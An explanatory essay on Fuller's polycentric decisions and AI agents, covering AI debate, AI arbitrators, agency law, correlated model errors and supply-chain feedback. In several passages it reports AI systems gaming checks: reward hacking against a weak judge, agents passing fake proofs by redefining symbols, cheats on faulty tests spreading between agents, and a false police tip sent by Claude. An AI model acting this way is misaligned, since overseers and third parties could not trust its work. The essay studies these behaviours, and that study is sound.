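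These results are about claims rather than plans, but they suggest which claims about a plan people could safely leave to a debate. If one plan for Friday beats its rival by 50 points, a few bad estimates will not change the ranking. The hospital's best plan beats the next best by only one point, so one mistake about the beds could reverse their ranking. The claim that no theatre is double-booked is even more fragile, because one clash makes it false, but a simple program can search for clashes. The difficult claims depend on a single fact that nobody can look up, such as whether the night staff could manage two more patients.

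Asking the agent to explain itself would not be enough, because it could give a fluent explanation for a good schedule or a bad one. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), whose examples include audits of long schedules, a check counts as evidence only if it has a known chance of exposing a conflict, however the AI system answers. By contrast, if one patient in ten has no bed, someone who picks twenty patients at random and checks whether each has a bed has about an 88 per cent chance of finding at least one without.

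### What happened with real judges

People seem to learn something from a debate. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested 507 people on scientific and technical subjects that few of them were likely to know. The participants chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent, which is still not much better than guessing. Accuracy did not improve when a single AI adviser argued for one answer instead. It improved more when several judges cast weighted votes, rising from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent.

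Among the AI judges, GPT-5.2 rose from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 79 per cent, although that fall was not statistically significant.

Judges also respond to style. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) asked 369 people to judge debates about who was guilty in a detective story. In some debates, one side used jargon, padding, logical fallacies or a strategically placed first impression. These tricks moved judgments 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether it accused the culprit or an innocent suspect. The figure probably overstates the effect of an ordinary rhetorical trick, because the researchers kept only debates in which the trick had swayed at least one of six AI models. But training a system to win debates would reward it for finding tricks that work.

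*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind experiment that trained a model on mathematics problems by rewarding answers that a weaker model judged correct. Without an opponent, the model learned to write wrong answers that the judge accepted. When a critic argued against it, the judge stayed reliable for much longer, and the model's best accuracy was 74.7 per cent instead of 72.6. Training against the true answers gave 77.3 per cent. The researchers had to limit the critic to 150 words because, in early trials without a limit, it won almost every time by writing at length.

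A long exchange may not be necessary. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested five pairs of models on programming and logic problems. Adding a critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three of the pairs, on a measure that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers. In those pairs, the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of summarising them. Further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference.

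This suggests that the hospital could ask a second system for its best objection to a plan and have someone check the objection, which would take much less work than staging a long argument. But these experiments all used questions with known right answers, so none tested whether a judge could decide how much a surgeon's convenience should count against a patient's wait for a bed.

### Arguing about a plan and arguing for oneself

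Although an AI debate resembles a court case, the debaters have no stake in what happens on Friday. Irving and colleagues note that, unlike opponents in a legal argument, debaters may choose what to argue for and can even support the same answer. This helps in finding the best plan. A debater can win by pointing out any serious flaw, whoever it affects, so it has a reason to mention patients who weren't invited to a hearing. It also has a reason to propose the lounge and the pharmacist together, which neither manager would have done.

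None of this gives the patients a hearing in Fuller's sense, because they take no part in it. A debater may describe a patient's needs wrongly, with nobody present to correct the mistake, or drop them because another argument is more likely to win. Since the debate follows a single line, most people's objections will never come up. Leaving them out hardly matters if the aim is to test whether a plan is the best one, because one decisive flaw is enough. It is much harder to justify to a nurse whose objection was true and serious but would not have changed the result.

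People who argue for themselves have nearly the opposite strengths. The colleague who objects to a Friday list knows how it would affect her and can correct mistakes about that. But she may exaggerate the harm, and she has little reason to look for the plan that is best for everyone else. In the example, the three surgeons and their three colleagues could together supply every 5 and 3 without any of them mentioning beds.

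A hospital could use each process for what it does well. Staff and patients would say how particular changes would affect them, the agent would draw up a complete plan from this, and a second system would argue for a rival plan. The example scores every effect on one scale so that they can be added up, and a debate can expose an error in the addition. But the people who run the hospital would still have to decide how many points a surgeon's free Thursday is worth compared with a patient's night on a trolley, and take responsibility for that decision.

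## Can an AI system find and hear everyone its decision affects?

A hospital that wants patients and staff to say how a plan would affect them has to know whom to ask. Fuller argued that courts would in practice be too slow to set prices and, more fundamentally, that they could not tell whom to hear until they had a price in mind.

Software has largely dealt with the practical complaint. An agent can write to six hundred students in a minute and read their replies as they come in, so the main delay is the time the students need to think. Whether software can also deal with the deeper complaint depends on what information it has about the people concerned.

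### Working out whom to ask

A court relies mostly on the parties to tell it who else has an interest in the case. An AI agent with good records can work out who a possible plan would affect, and it can do this for many plans before choosing one.

Suppose the school could move chemistry to any of 30 slots, and each slot would disturb a different, roughly random tenth of its 600 students. Each slot would affect only 60 students, but the chance that a given student is affected by none of the 30 is 0.9³⁰, or about 4 per cent, so roughly 575 students have an interest in the choice. A hearing would have to include almost the whole school, which is Fuller's difficulty on a small scale. On average, though, each of those students is affected by only about three slots, so the agent can ask the cellist about just her three, and she can answer quickly.

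Each student then has something definite to argue about. The method works because there are only 30 options. But there are far too many complete timetables to list, so the agent has to pick a few before it asks anyone, and a student whose best timetable is not among them can only comment on worse ones. The replies may also change the plan so that it affects other people, whom the agent then has to ask too. The school would eventually have to set a date to stop asking.

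Records are also incomplete. The cellist's grandmother, who drives her to a lesson every Tuesday, is probably not in the school's database. A factory's buying agent has a harder job, because a supplier will not normally reveal who its other customers are. The supplier's own agent could warn them without naming anybody, but the supplier has little reason to reveal that it is about to let a customer down. With aluminium, nobody can yet list everyone affected, because whether a higher price hurts a particular cannery depends on whether its rivals switch to steel, and they have not decided.

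Better records would also intrude on students' privacy. To trace every effect of a timetable, the agent would need to know about medical appointments, religious observance and which parent a child stays with on Wednesdays. Some students would rather put up with an occasional bad timetable than have the school hold all that information.

Fuller's deeper objection is now much weaker inside a school or a hospital, where one organization already keeps records on nearly everyone affected, but it is about as strong as ever in a market.

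### What an agent owes a stranger

Finding outsiders does them little good unless the agent has some duty towards them. In *AI Agents and the Law*, Riedl and Desai (2025) looked for such duties in agency law, which governs people who act on behalf of others. Agency law includes a third party, because a human agent typically deals with somebody else for her principal. Riedl and Desai argue that computer scientists, who usually picture only a user and an agent, have neglected both this third party and the agent's duty of loyalty.

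Their example of disloyalty is a shopping agent whose user wants an item for less than $500. The agent finds it at $425 and at $450, and buys it at $450 because the company that runs the agent has a deal with that seller. The user may never learn of the cheaper offer. The seller, meanwhile, needs to know whom the agent is buying for to decide whether to do business with that person and whom to hold responsible if something goes wrong.

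These duties protect fewer people than the phrase "third party" suggests. In agency law, the third party is the one the agent deals with, such as the shop or the airline. The supplier's other customer, whose delivery is delayed by a week, doesn't deal with the factory's agent, and the cellist doesn't deal with the school's. The duty of loyalty may even work against them, since it requires the agent to act for its principal's benefit. Riedl and Desai point out that a principal's authority never overrides the law, so a loyal agent still may not steal or defraud. But the law may not stop the agent from taking away the cellist's lunch hour.

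Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, treat agency law as a list of harms and look to computer science for ways to avoid them. The law controls human agents partly by making them financially liable. An agent authorized to spend $100 on a courier who spends $150 may have to pay the difference herself. Software has no money of its own, so Desai and Riedl rely partly on the interfaces through which an agent reaches other systems, which can limit what it can do. They are mostly concerned with commerce, but a school could protect outsiders in the same way. Its timetable database could reject any change that left a student without lunch, whichever agent requested it. This would protect the cellist even from an agent with poor judgment, but only against harms that somebody had thought to list.

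Plans for settling disputes between agents have the same gap. *The Missing Layer in AI-Driven Commerce* (American Arbitration Association, 2026) summarises a framework that the association's president helped write. The framework covers who is behind an agent's action, on whose behalf they are acting, what the parties agreed, and how far the agent's authority extended. A tribunal with good answers to all four questions could settle a dispute between the factory and its supplier without discovering that another customer had lost her place in the queue.

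The developers' own rules go somewhat further. The constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026 compares Claude to a contractor who builds what clients want but follows the safety codes that protect other people. Claude should consider how likely and how severe a harm is, how many people it would affect and whether anyone could undo it. In a negotiation, Claude should be honest and considerate towards the other side without representing its interests. Under OpenAI's Model Spec, as revised in September 2025, an agent works within an agreed scope that includes which side effects are acceptable. The people who agree to that scope are the agent's principals, although other parts of the document limit the harm it may do to anyone.

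Rules like these require an agent to give the cellist's interests some weight. But she has no way to tell the agent if it has misunderstood them, and she may not know that it has made a decision about her.

A company can't offer outsiders a hearing until it has noticed what its agent did to them and told them. In July 2026, Claude sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police's website about unsolved murders, as Anthropic disclosed that October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. The police had marked the tip as spam, so it probably took little of their time. But two months went by before anyone detected and reported what had happened, a delay that the police called "unacceptable", according to Fortune. If officers had believed the tip, they might have spent time on it that they needed for real leads. The victims' relatives might have got their hopes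 up for nothing, and neither group would have known whom to ask for an explanation.

### Could another AI system hear the complaint?

An outsider who finds out about the decision needs somebody to complain to, and a school that receives hundreds of complaints may be tempted to let a second AI system decide them. Two experiments give some idea of how such a system would behave.

In the first, *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o an appeal that 31 American federal judges had decided in an earlier study. A military leader had supplied an army that committed atrocities, and the question was whether convicting him required proof that he had directed his help specifically at the crimes. Half the judges received a precedent that supported conviction, and the other half received one that supported reversal. The judges also read about either a defendant who regretted the war and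 later worked for reconciliation or one who showed no remorse and ridiculed the tribunal. This difference should not have mattered in law.

GPT-4o decided each of the four versions 25 times. It tended to follow the precedent, and the defendant's character had no significant effect on its decisions. The judges showed roughly the opposite pattern. When the precedent supported conviction and the defendant was sympathetic, GPT-4o upheld the conviction every time, but only about 40 per cent of the judges did. In twelve of fourteen repeat tests, most of them on other models, the decisions were again closer to those of law students in a related study than to those of the judges.

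Posner and Saran's conclusion that GPT-4o was probably the worse judge seems hasty. They argue that otherwise we would have to believe that students judge better than professionals, but students might well do better at this exercise. The judges had an hour for a case with a very long record, and three of them gave reasons that supported the opposite result from the one they chose. The precedents were also persuasive rather than binding, so a judge who departed from one was not necessarily breaking the law.

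The second experiment used a more ordinary case, in which a passenger was severely injured while her friend was driving. Her damages for pain and suffering were $750,000. Kansas law limited such damages to $250,000 and Nebraska law did not, so the amount she could recover depended on which state's law applied. In some versions, a court in Wyoming had to use the law of the place where the accident happened. In others, a court in South Dakota had to use the law of the state most closely connected with the case, which the experiment's designers took to be the state where both friends lived.

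Posner and Saran (2026) report in *Silicon Formalism* that GPT-5 chose the expected law in all 200 runs, while 61 federal judges did so 52 per cent of the time. The judges seem to have disliked the limit on damages. They applied it in 31 per cent of their decisions, although applying it was the expected answer in 46 per cent. Some of the judges' departures from the expected answer may not have been mistakes, particularly in South Dakota, where the vaguer test gave them room to do what they thought was fair.

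Both experiments support using AI to apply a known rule to a complete file. In both, the model answered the sort of question that Fuller thought courts could handle, with two sides, full written arguments and a choice between two answers, and it was not asked whether the file left anyone out.

Strict attention to rules could hurt the cellist, because no rule covers her case. A student whose medical exemption the agent had overlooked would probably do well before such a judge, since she could point to a rule. When Posner and Saran told GPT-4o that real judges respond to sympathy and that it should take sympathy into account, the model often mentioned the defendant's later good works and then dismissed them as irrelevant.

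A complaint's wording might matter too. Posner and Saran cite work by Choi that found language models highly sensitive to phrasing, and a study in which some older models gave inconsistent answers to as many as half of the questions when they were repeated. The newest models did best in Posner and Saran's own tests. A school could easily check for this problem by submitting old complaints in several wordings.

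The American Arbitration Association already offers an AI arbitrator for a narrow range of cases. Its *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025) announced a system trained on the association's past construction awards. The system at first accepted only two-party construction cases with no evidence beyond documents, and the association left cases with more parties for later. According to the association's current *AI Arbitrator* page, the system now also takes commercial cases, but every case must still have only two parties and rely only on documents. Both parties must agree to use it.

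The procedure has several steps:

1. Each side submits its arguments, evidence and legal sources.
2. The AI system summarises them, and the parties correct the summaries.
3. The system analyses the main issues and drafts an award.
4. A human arbitrator reviews the analysis and the draft, changes whatever needs changing, and issues the award.

The American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitration Explained* makes clear that there is no hearing with the arbitrator. The association says that early construction cases finished 20 to 25 per cent faster and cost at least 35 per cent less. At the second step, a party can see whether the system has interpreted its case correctly before anyone decides it, which is a real gain for participation. But the parties never see the system's analysis of the issues or its draft award. This matters less in a two-sided dispute over an unpaid invoice, where the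 parties already know what they are arguing about, than it would in Fuller's wage case.

A problem in building work can affect many people. If the steel arrives late, the electrician and the plasterer have to wait, and the tenants move in a month late. By the time a case reaches the AI arbitrator, it has been narrowed to two parties and the question of what one owes the other. The association has chosen a sensible place to start, but we will not learn much from a successful record there about how an AI system would handle everyone on the building site.

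Courts also seem reluctant to let software decide a dispute alone, even when both parties agree to it. In Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution*, a scholar doubts that American courts would enforce an award that no human had approved. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* reports that a Canadian court set aside an award because the arbitrator relied too heavily on AI.

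### Consultation instead of a hearing

The cellist may need only a weaker kind of participation than a judge provides. The American legal scholar Melvin Eisenberg described one in *Participation, Responsiveness, and the Consultative Process* (1978), a reply to Fuller. On his account, a judge has to pay attention to what the parties present, explain her decision in a way that answers them, and base it on their proofs and arguments. He called this last requirement strong responsiveness. Someone who merely consults people has to listen to them, and may owe them an explanation, but can decide on other grounds.

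This suits a timetable much better than adjudication does. Six hundred students will make conflicting arguments, and the best timetable may be one that nobody argued for, so the agent cannot be strongly responsive to every argument. It can still read everything the students send and reply to each of them, which a deputy head would seldom have time to do. For example, it might tell the cellist that keeping her lunch hour would have meant eleven other students losing theirs, and show her which classes would have moved.

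American government agencies use a form of consultation called notice and comment when they make rules. The agency publishes a proposed rule, accepts written comments from anyone, and publishes the final rule with an explanation. Courts may reject the rule if the agency ignored a serious objection. This process gives everyone the same specific proposal to respond to, but the people who comment tend to be those paid to read such notices.

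An agent could improve on this by sending personal notices. Hardly any student will read a forty-page draft timetable, but most would read a message saying that it removes their Thursday lunch. But students have AI assistants too, and one annoyed family could produce two hundred polished objections in an afternoon. The school's agent would have to look for new facts instead of counting objections, so one accurate message that the laboratory has no technician on Wednesdays should outweigh all two hundred.

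Representatives are the traditional solution when there are too many people to hear. The orchestra's conductor could speak for its members, but he would probably defend the rehearsal, while the cellist is concerned about lunch. The parents whom the court grouped together in the Norwalk school case had a similar problem. A panel chosen by lot avoids the conductor's bias, but a panel of twelve drawn from the sixty affected students would have only a one-in-five chance of including the cellist. Representatives work best when the people they represent want much the same thing, but in a polycentric decision those people are often competing with each other.

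The representative could also be an agent. *Superintelligence and Law* describes how agents might sue on behalf of their principals, for example when a data supplier fails to deliver, although they would face serious legal obstacles. More modestly, a student's agent could watch the timetable and object to changes that hurt her. It would need to know what she wants, and would have to guess if she had never told it.

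### Guessing what people would say

The school might go further and have its agent imagine all six hundred students' objections without asking anybody. How well this works depends on what the agent knows about the students. Park, Zou, Shaw and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, had an AI system interview 1,052 Americans for about two hours each, then used each transcript to build a simulated version of the person. The simulations predicted people's answers to a standard social survey 85 per cent as accurately as the people reproduced their own answers two weeks later. If someone repeated 80 per cent of her answers, a simulation with that relative accuracy would get 68 per cent right.

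This is impressive, given how inconsistent people are. But spending two hours with every student in the school would take 1,200 hours of their time, so the agent might as well ask them about the timetable directly. Survey questions are also broader than the questions a timetable raises. A person's views on taxes and religion may be little help in predicting whether she would rather miss lunch or orchestra.

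A model may do much worse when it has less information. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran also asked GPT-4o to predict how many of 25 federal judges would uphold the conviction in each version of the war crimes case. When the precedent supported conviction, it predicted 18 of 25, or 72 per cent, for each defendant. In the original study, about 40 per cent of the judges upheld the sympathetic defendant's conviction, and all of them upheld the other defendant's. The prediction was close to the overall average but far from the actual rate for either defendant.

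The study had few judges, and GPT-4o is now an old model, but the way it failed is still a warning for anyone who wants to simulate outsiders. Posner and Saran suggest that it may have relied on the general fact that most appeals fail. Similarly, a model might predict from most teenagers' preference for finishing school early that students will welcome a timetable with no lunch break. It could be right about five hundred of them and wrong about the cellist, and the school most needs to hear from people whose situation is unusual.

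In the same study, the judges never mentioned sympathy in their written reasons, although it appears to have affected their decisions. A model that learns about people from their writing may learn how they justify themselves but miss their motives. For example, students who complain about a timetable may write about their education when they mainly want to sit with their friends.

If the guesses became almost perfect, they would supply much of the information that a hearing is supposed to produce. That may be enough for a trivial change, such as moving a class to the room next door. But people do more in a hearing than reveal preferences they already have. The cellist might offer to eat her lunch while the orchestra tunes up, if the conductor allowed it, which would create an option that was not in the agent's plan. She might also give way once she learnt that a friend would otherwise miss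 physiotherapy. A good enough simulation might predict even these responses, but only the student herself can make the offer, and she could still decide not to.

By Fuller's definition, simulating a person's argument does not give them a hearing, just as predicting their vote does not let them vote. If a polling company could predict every vote correctly, cancelling the election would save the country a good deal of money, but voters would still be right to object that they had lost control over the result. A hearing gives people less control than a vote does, but it lets them insist on an answer.

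Predictions are still useful for deciding whom to ask. The agent could estimate which students would object most strongly and write to them first, then write to thirty others picked at random. If ten of those thirty raised serious objections, the school would know that the estimates were poor. The agent could also tell each student what it had assumed about her. A message to the cellist might say that the plan assumes she cares more about orchestra than her Thursday lunch, and ask whether that is right, which she could answer in one word.

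## Can case-by-case correction contain effects that spread?

Even an agent that writes to the right students will get some timetables wrong. Courts make mistakes too, and the best defence of deciding one case at a time is that courts can correct earlier mistakes in later cases.

### Learning from the next case

Fuller thought flexible precedents could absorb hidden polycentric effects because he saw deciding cases as a "collaborative" process "projected through time". Suppose the railway in his example builds three underpasses in the first year, and a worker dies in the blasting. The judge in the next crossing case can take account of that death, which the first judge could not have known about. By the tenth case, the rule may have grown, without a plan, to allow for traffic, sight lines and the hardness of the rock.

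This is a good answer to anyone who thinks a polycentric problem needs a planner who understands all of it in advance. But it depends on four conditions:

1. The mistake comes to light, and people can recognise it as a mistake.
2. Somebody complains to a body that can act.
3. A later decider can change the rule, and the change reaches those who follow it.
4. The harm done in the meantime is bearable.

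The railway meets these conditions largely because digging is slow. If it had blasted at all 200 crossings in the first month, the deaths would have happened before the second case. Speed is only part of the difficulty, and applying Fuller's defence to AI agents is an inference, since he was writing about courts.

### One model in a thousand schools

Suppose a thousand schools each have a deputy head with a one in a hundred chance of leaving the orchestra without lunch. On average ten schools will make the mistake, and their students can point to the other 990. If all the schools use the same model with similar instructions, the average may still be ten, but with a 99 per cent chance that no school makes the mistake and a 1 per cent chance that they all do. If they all make it, students can't point to a school that does better, and people may assume that musicians don't get lunch.

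Courts can catch mistakes by comparing decisions. When two judges decide similar cases differently, lawyers notice, and a higher court can choose between the two rulings. Copies of one model will mostly agree, so their mistakes usually won't produce conflicting decisions that reveal a problem.

Buying models from different companies would help less than one might hope, because the models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, whereas picking wrong answers at random would have produced a match a third of the time. More accurate models made more similar errors. On 568 forecasting questions, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between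 the errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

Part of this agreement may come from the questions. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) points out that models may succeed on the same easy questions and fail on the same hard ones without otherwise depending on each other, so whether they agree "too much" depends on what their agreement is compared with. But when every agent makes the same mistake, the reason matters little to the cellist.

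Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which each firm interviewed the quarter of applicants it ranked highest. If 20 firms ranked people at random, only about 0.3 per cent of applicants would get no interview anywhere. When each firm picked a language model at random to do the ranking, about 20 per cent got none. The job was the same at every firm, so some of these applicants were probably rejected everywhere because they were unsuited to it, not by mistake. An applicant whom the models wrongly rank low can't tell this from any one rejection, because every firm rejects three-quarters of its applicants.

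A shared model does have an advantage once somebody finds the mistake, because the developer can correct it everywhere with one update. But the update works more like a general rule than a ruling on one case, since it also decides cases that nobody has examined. Suppose the developer retrains the model to keep rehearsals out of the lunch hour. The cellist can now eat, but the orchestra at another school, where the buses leave at three, loses the only time it could meet. A judge applying a precedent can ask whether the facts of the new case are different, whereas an update takes effect without anyone asking.

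The school could keep the correction local by adding it to its own agent's instructions or to a case repository of the school's decisions. The developer could then wait to see whether many schools add the same correction before changing the model for everyone. That would be closer to what Fuller had in mind, though musicians at the other schools would go hungry for longer.

### Complaints with nowhere to go

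A delivery may be late because a factory's agent asked for its parts early, the supplier's agent rearranged the queue, and a third company's scheduling tool failed to show who would be worse off. Each company could check its own records and find nothing wrong. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) calls this the many-hands problem, in which responsibility, control and knowledge are so divided that nobody sees the whole risk or has to answer for it.

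The European Union's AI Act requires some providers to report a serious incident when they can establish a causal link to their system. With agents, that link may be the hardest thing to establish. Companies that make the tools agents use mostly fall outside the Act's main categories. People can complain to national authorities, but the Act gives them no right to sue, although other EU laws may. In the United States, a third party may have a claim against a principal who was careless in choosing or supervising an agent (Gabison and Xian, 2025, *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*). To bring that claim, the supplier's other customer would first have to find out that an agent had caused her delay.

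Regulators also have few staff. Gardhouse and colleagues report that the EU's AI Office had 125 staff in late 2025, including those who promote AI and robotics. METR, a private organisation that tests advanced models, had 30 people working almost entirely on the risks of agents.

A fixed number of reviewers is a particular problem when mistakes multiply. Suppose every two mistakes lead to one more each day, and reviewers can correct 20 a day. If there are 30 mistakes at the start, the reviewers will have corrected all of them by the fourth day. If there are 50, there will be more than 600 after ten days. The threshold is 40, where the 20 new mistakes each day equal the 20 corrections. The outcome therefore depends heavily on how many places a mistake starts in, and a shared model can introduce the same mistake in hundreds of places at once.

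Even a complaint made promptly achieves nothing if nobody who hears it can act. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a group of agents that worked on mathematical problems and shared a library of accepted proofs. One agent found that it could redefine the symbols in a theorem, which made an unproven conjecture trivially true without changing its text. The checker accepted the result, and the platform added it to the library, where other agents looked for good techniques.

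The group solved 37 problems honestly, then used fake proofs to "solve" the remaining 34 in 27 minutes, according to the technology site tbreak. About 24 per cent of the agents objected by auditing the fake proofs, warning others or filing complaints, but they had no means of stopping the cheating or power to revise the results. Agents may not always complain so readily. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, a review of real incidents, found signs that bad behaviour had spread among agents, but no evidence that any agent had tried to report it.

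### What a rejected cheat teaches

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) gives reasons to doubt an assumption behind the arithmetic about reviewers, that correcting a mistake also ends its influence. The study consisted of 17 experiments using six leading models and about 20,000 agents, with predictions and analysis methods fixed in advance.

Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct program could pass. Its instructions forbade tailoring code to the tests and told it to stop and explain if the task was impossible. Writing code to return the wrong answer that the test expected, for example, counted as cheating. Only 7 per cent of agents cheated when working alone.

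In most of the other experiments, agents could read a record of their teammates' code, often with a label showing whether the system had accepted each piece. These are results for GPT-5.6 Luna, the model behind about four-fifths of the agents:

| What the agent could see | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, labelled accepted | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
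| A cheat that an AI reviewer had nearly always rejected | 34% |
| An accepted cheat and a teammate's warning | 82% |
| A cheat with no label and the same warning | 20% |

The rows come from several experiments, so small differences between them mean little. The AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 34 per cent of the agents that then read the record cheated. Vaid concludes that rejection offers little protection. That seems slightly too strong, since the rate is far below 94 per cent, though still about five times the rate for agents working alone. One likely reason these agents cheated is that the record contained the cheat as well as the verdict, and the cheat showed how to pass the faulty test that every honest solution had failed.

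Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the unlabelled code of six neighbours. Vaid then planted one cheat in each network, and the share of agents cheating rose from 11 per cent in the next round to 30 per cent three rounds later. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. Cheating stayed at about 12 per cent where honest agents posted warnings. The cheating did not carry over to a second problem, on which all 3,055 agents in the networks followed the rule.

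These results suggest that a correct ruling in a single case can fail to contain the behaviour it prohibits. In its own experiment, the audit note cut cheating from 96 to 68 per cent, so reversing a bad approval repaired only part of the damage. A warning worked much better when the system had not yet approved the cheat.

The experiments are less informative about the cellist's timetable, because every task involved an act that the rules plainly forbade, whereas a timetable can make her miss lunch without breaking any rule. The agents also weren't competing for anything. One agent's cheat did not use up a laboratory or a recovery bed that another needed, so the tasks were separable even though the behaviour spread.

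Models also differed. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. In *Do AI Coding Agents Cheat on Tests?*, Mawer (2026) ran the coding agent Claude Code 200 times on a project that contained an approved cheat. The agent never copied the cheat but also never removed it, so the bad precedent would have stayed in place for the next agent.

### Swings without a wrongdoer

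Effects can also spread through shortages and surpluses, even when nobody copies anyone else. Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, tested agents in the Beer Game, a classroom supply chain exercise. Each week, a retailer, a wholesaler and a distributor decide how much to order from the next company up the chain, and a factory decides how much to make. Deliveries take weeks, and only the retailer sees what customers buy. When people play, small changes in demand usually grow into large swings further up the chain, which economists call the bullwhip effect.

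The best agents cut costs by up to 80 per cent compared with teams of students, but their results varied when the researchers replayed exactly the same game. With Qwen-3 4B, a small model, the average cost over 30 runs was 1,585 and the worst was 2,847. The retailer's orders were similar each time, but orders varied more the further up the chain they were placed, even when customers bought exactly four units every week.

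Nobody in such a chain needs to have done anything wrong. In *MANGO Arena* (Amar, 2026), four agents ran a similar chain whose customers bought about 12 units a period. One retailer ordered 0, 18, 18, 18, 12, 0, 0, 24, 24, 0, 12 and 0. The variance of orders was 7 to 25 times that of demand at the retailer and 13 to 179 times at the supplier. Yet no model tried to break the game's hard limits in more than 7 of its 288 decisions, and no agent proposed a side payment. An arbitrator who examined the orders one at a time would have found almost nothing to correct.

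The exact ratios are unreliable, because Amar used three small models and three sets of demand figures, and one ratio went from 8 to 134 when the same game was rerun. A textbook ordering formula also produced large swings. *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity* (2026) found that AI teams' orders varied much less than those of people in earlier studies. The swings seem to come at least as much from the delays and the divided control as from AI.

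In these conditions, correcting mistakes one at a time can make things worse. Suppose a shop is three crates short and deliveries take three weeks. If it orders three extra crates every week until the first ones arrive, it will have ordered nine. It then stops ordering for a while, and its supplier sees what looks like a collapse in demand. Each order was reasonable given the empty shelf, but the shop didn't account for the crates already on their way. *How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings* (2026) cites research in which language models made this mistake, as people do, and another study in which agents reduced the swings in orders by negotiating. A school could overcorrect in the same way if it answers September's complaints with changes that start in October.

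Long and colleagues also tried two kinds of training. Training one shared model on the experience of all four companies lowered the average cost to 952 and the worst to 1,353. Training a separate model for each company on only its own costs made the chain do worse than with no training. Complaints resemble the separate training because each one is about the complainant's own loss. If the resemblance holds, an agent could learn from thousands of justified complaints and still get worse at the timetable as a whole.

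### Acting before anyone complains

A general rule set in advance can apply to every copy of a model at once, without anyone having to complain. Vaid proposes, for example, that a system should accept code only after it passes tests that the agents cannot see. But agents may not follow a rule. All of Vaid's agents were instructed not to cheat, and some still did. Telling agents how the system works can also encourage cheating. Among agents that had seen nobody else's work, 30 of 68 cheated when told that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests, compared with 4 of 68 when not told this. Rules also have to specify what they forbid, which is difficult when the harm comes from many acceptable orders.

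Limiting the effects of each decision avoids that difficulty, because the limit applies whether or not anyone can say what is wrong with the decision. Long and colleagues capped each agent's spending at twice total customer demand. With the untrained Qwen model, this cut the average cost by 22 per cent and the worst by 45 per cent. A cap has to be tight enough to constrain the agents. Amar's companies could order no more than a truckload of 60 units, but that was five times what customers usually bought, and the swings were still enormous. A cap that is too tight, however, would stop an agent from responding to a real emergency. A cap on each decision also does not control the total, since a thousand agents could together empty a warehouse while each stayed within its limit.

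Reversible steps limit the harm from mistakes while people are finding them. If the school announces a change on Monday that starts the following week, it can withdraw the change on Thursday, before anyone misses lunch. Vaid's results support putting the delay before approval, when objections do the most good. But as Gardhouse and colleagues point out, undoing an agent's actions requires a safe earlier state to return to, and an automatic stop requires somebody to specify in advance what should trigger it. Once a supplier has shipped the parts to the wrong customer, it may not be able to get them back in time.

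Monitoring totals can reveal problems that don't show up in single cases. A school can count missed lunches, and the companies in a supply chain could compare total orders with what customers buy. In the Beer Game, telling every agent what customers had bought that week cut costs by 7 to 38 per cent, depending on the model. But the more advanced models did worse with five weeks of history and an analysis than with the current figure alone.

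Usually nobody can see the totals for a whole supply chain the way a head teacher can see a school's. Gardhouse and colleagues suggest that the AI Office or another central body pool the information companies already report under the AI Act. That would help investigators trace causes, but it would not show a surge in this week's orders, because companies file much of this information before a product goes on sale.

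Totals can also hide a serious loss to one person. If only four students' lunches go missing in a week, the total looks excellent, but all four may be the cellist's. An alarm set at fifty wouldn't go off, while one complaint from her would reveal the problem. The school could then change what it counts, such as by setting a limit on how many lunches any one student may lose. This keeps part of Fuller's gradual accommodation, since individual cases still improve the rules, but it doesn't rely on the cellist's complaint to contain a mistake that has already spread to a thousand schools.
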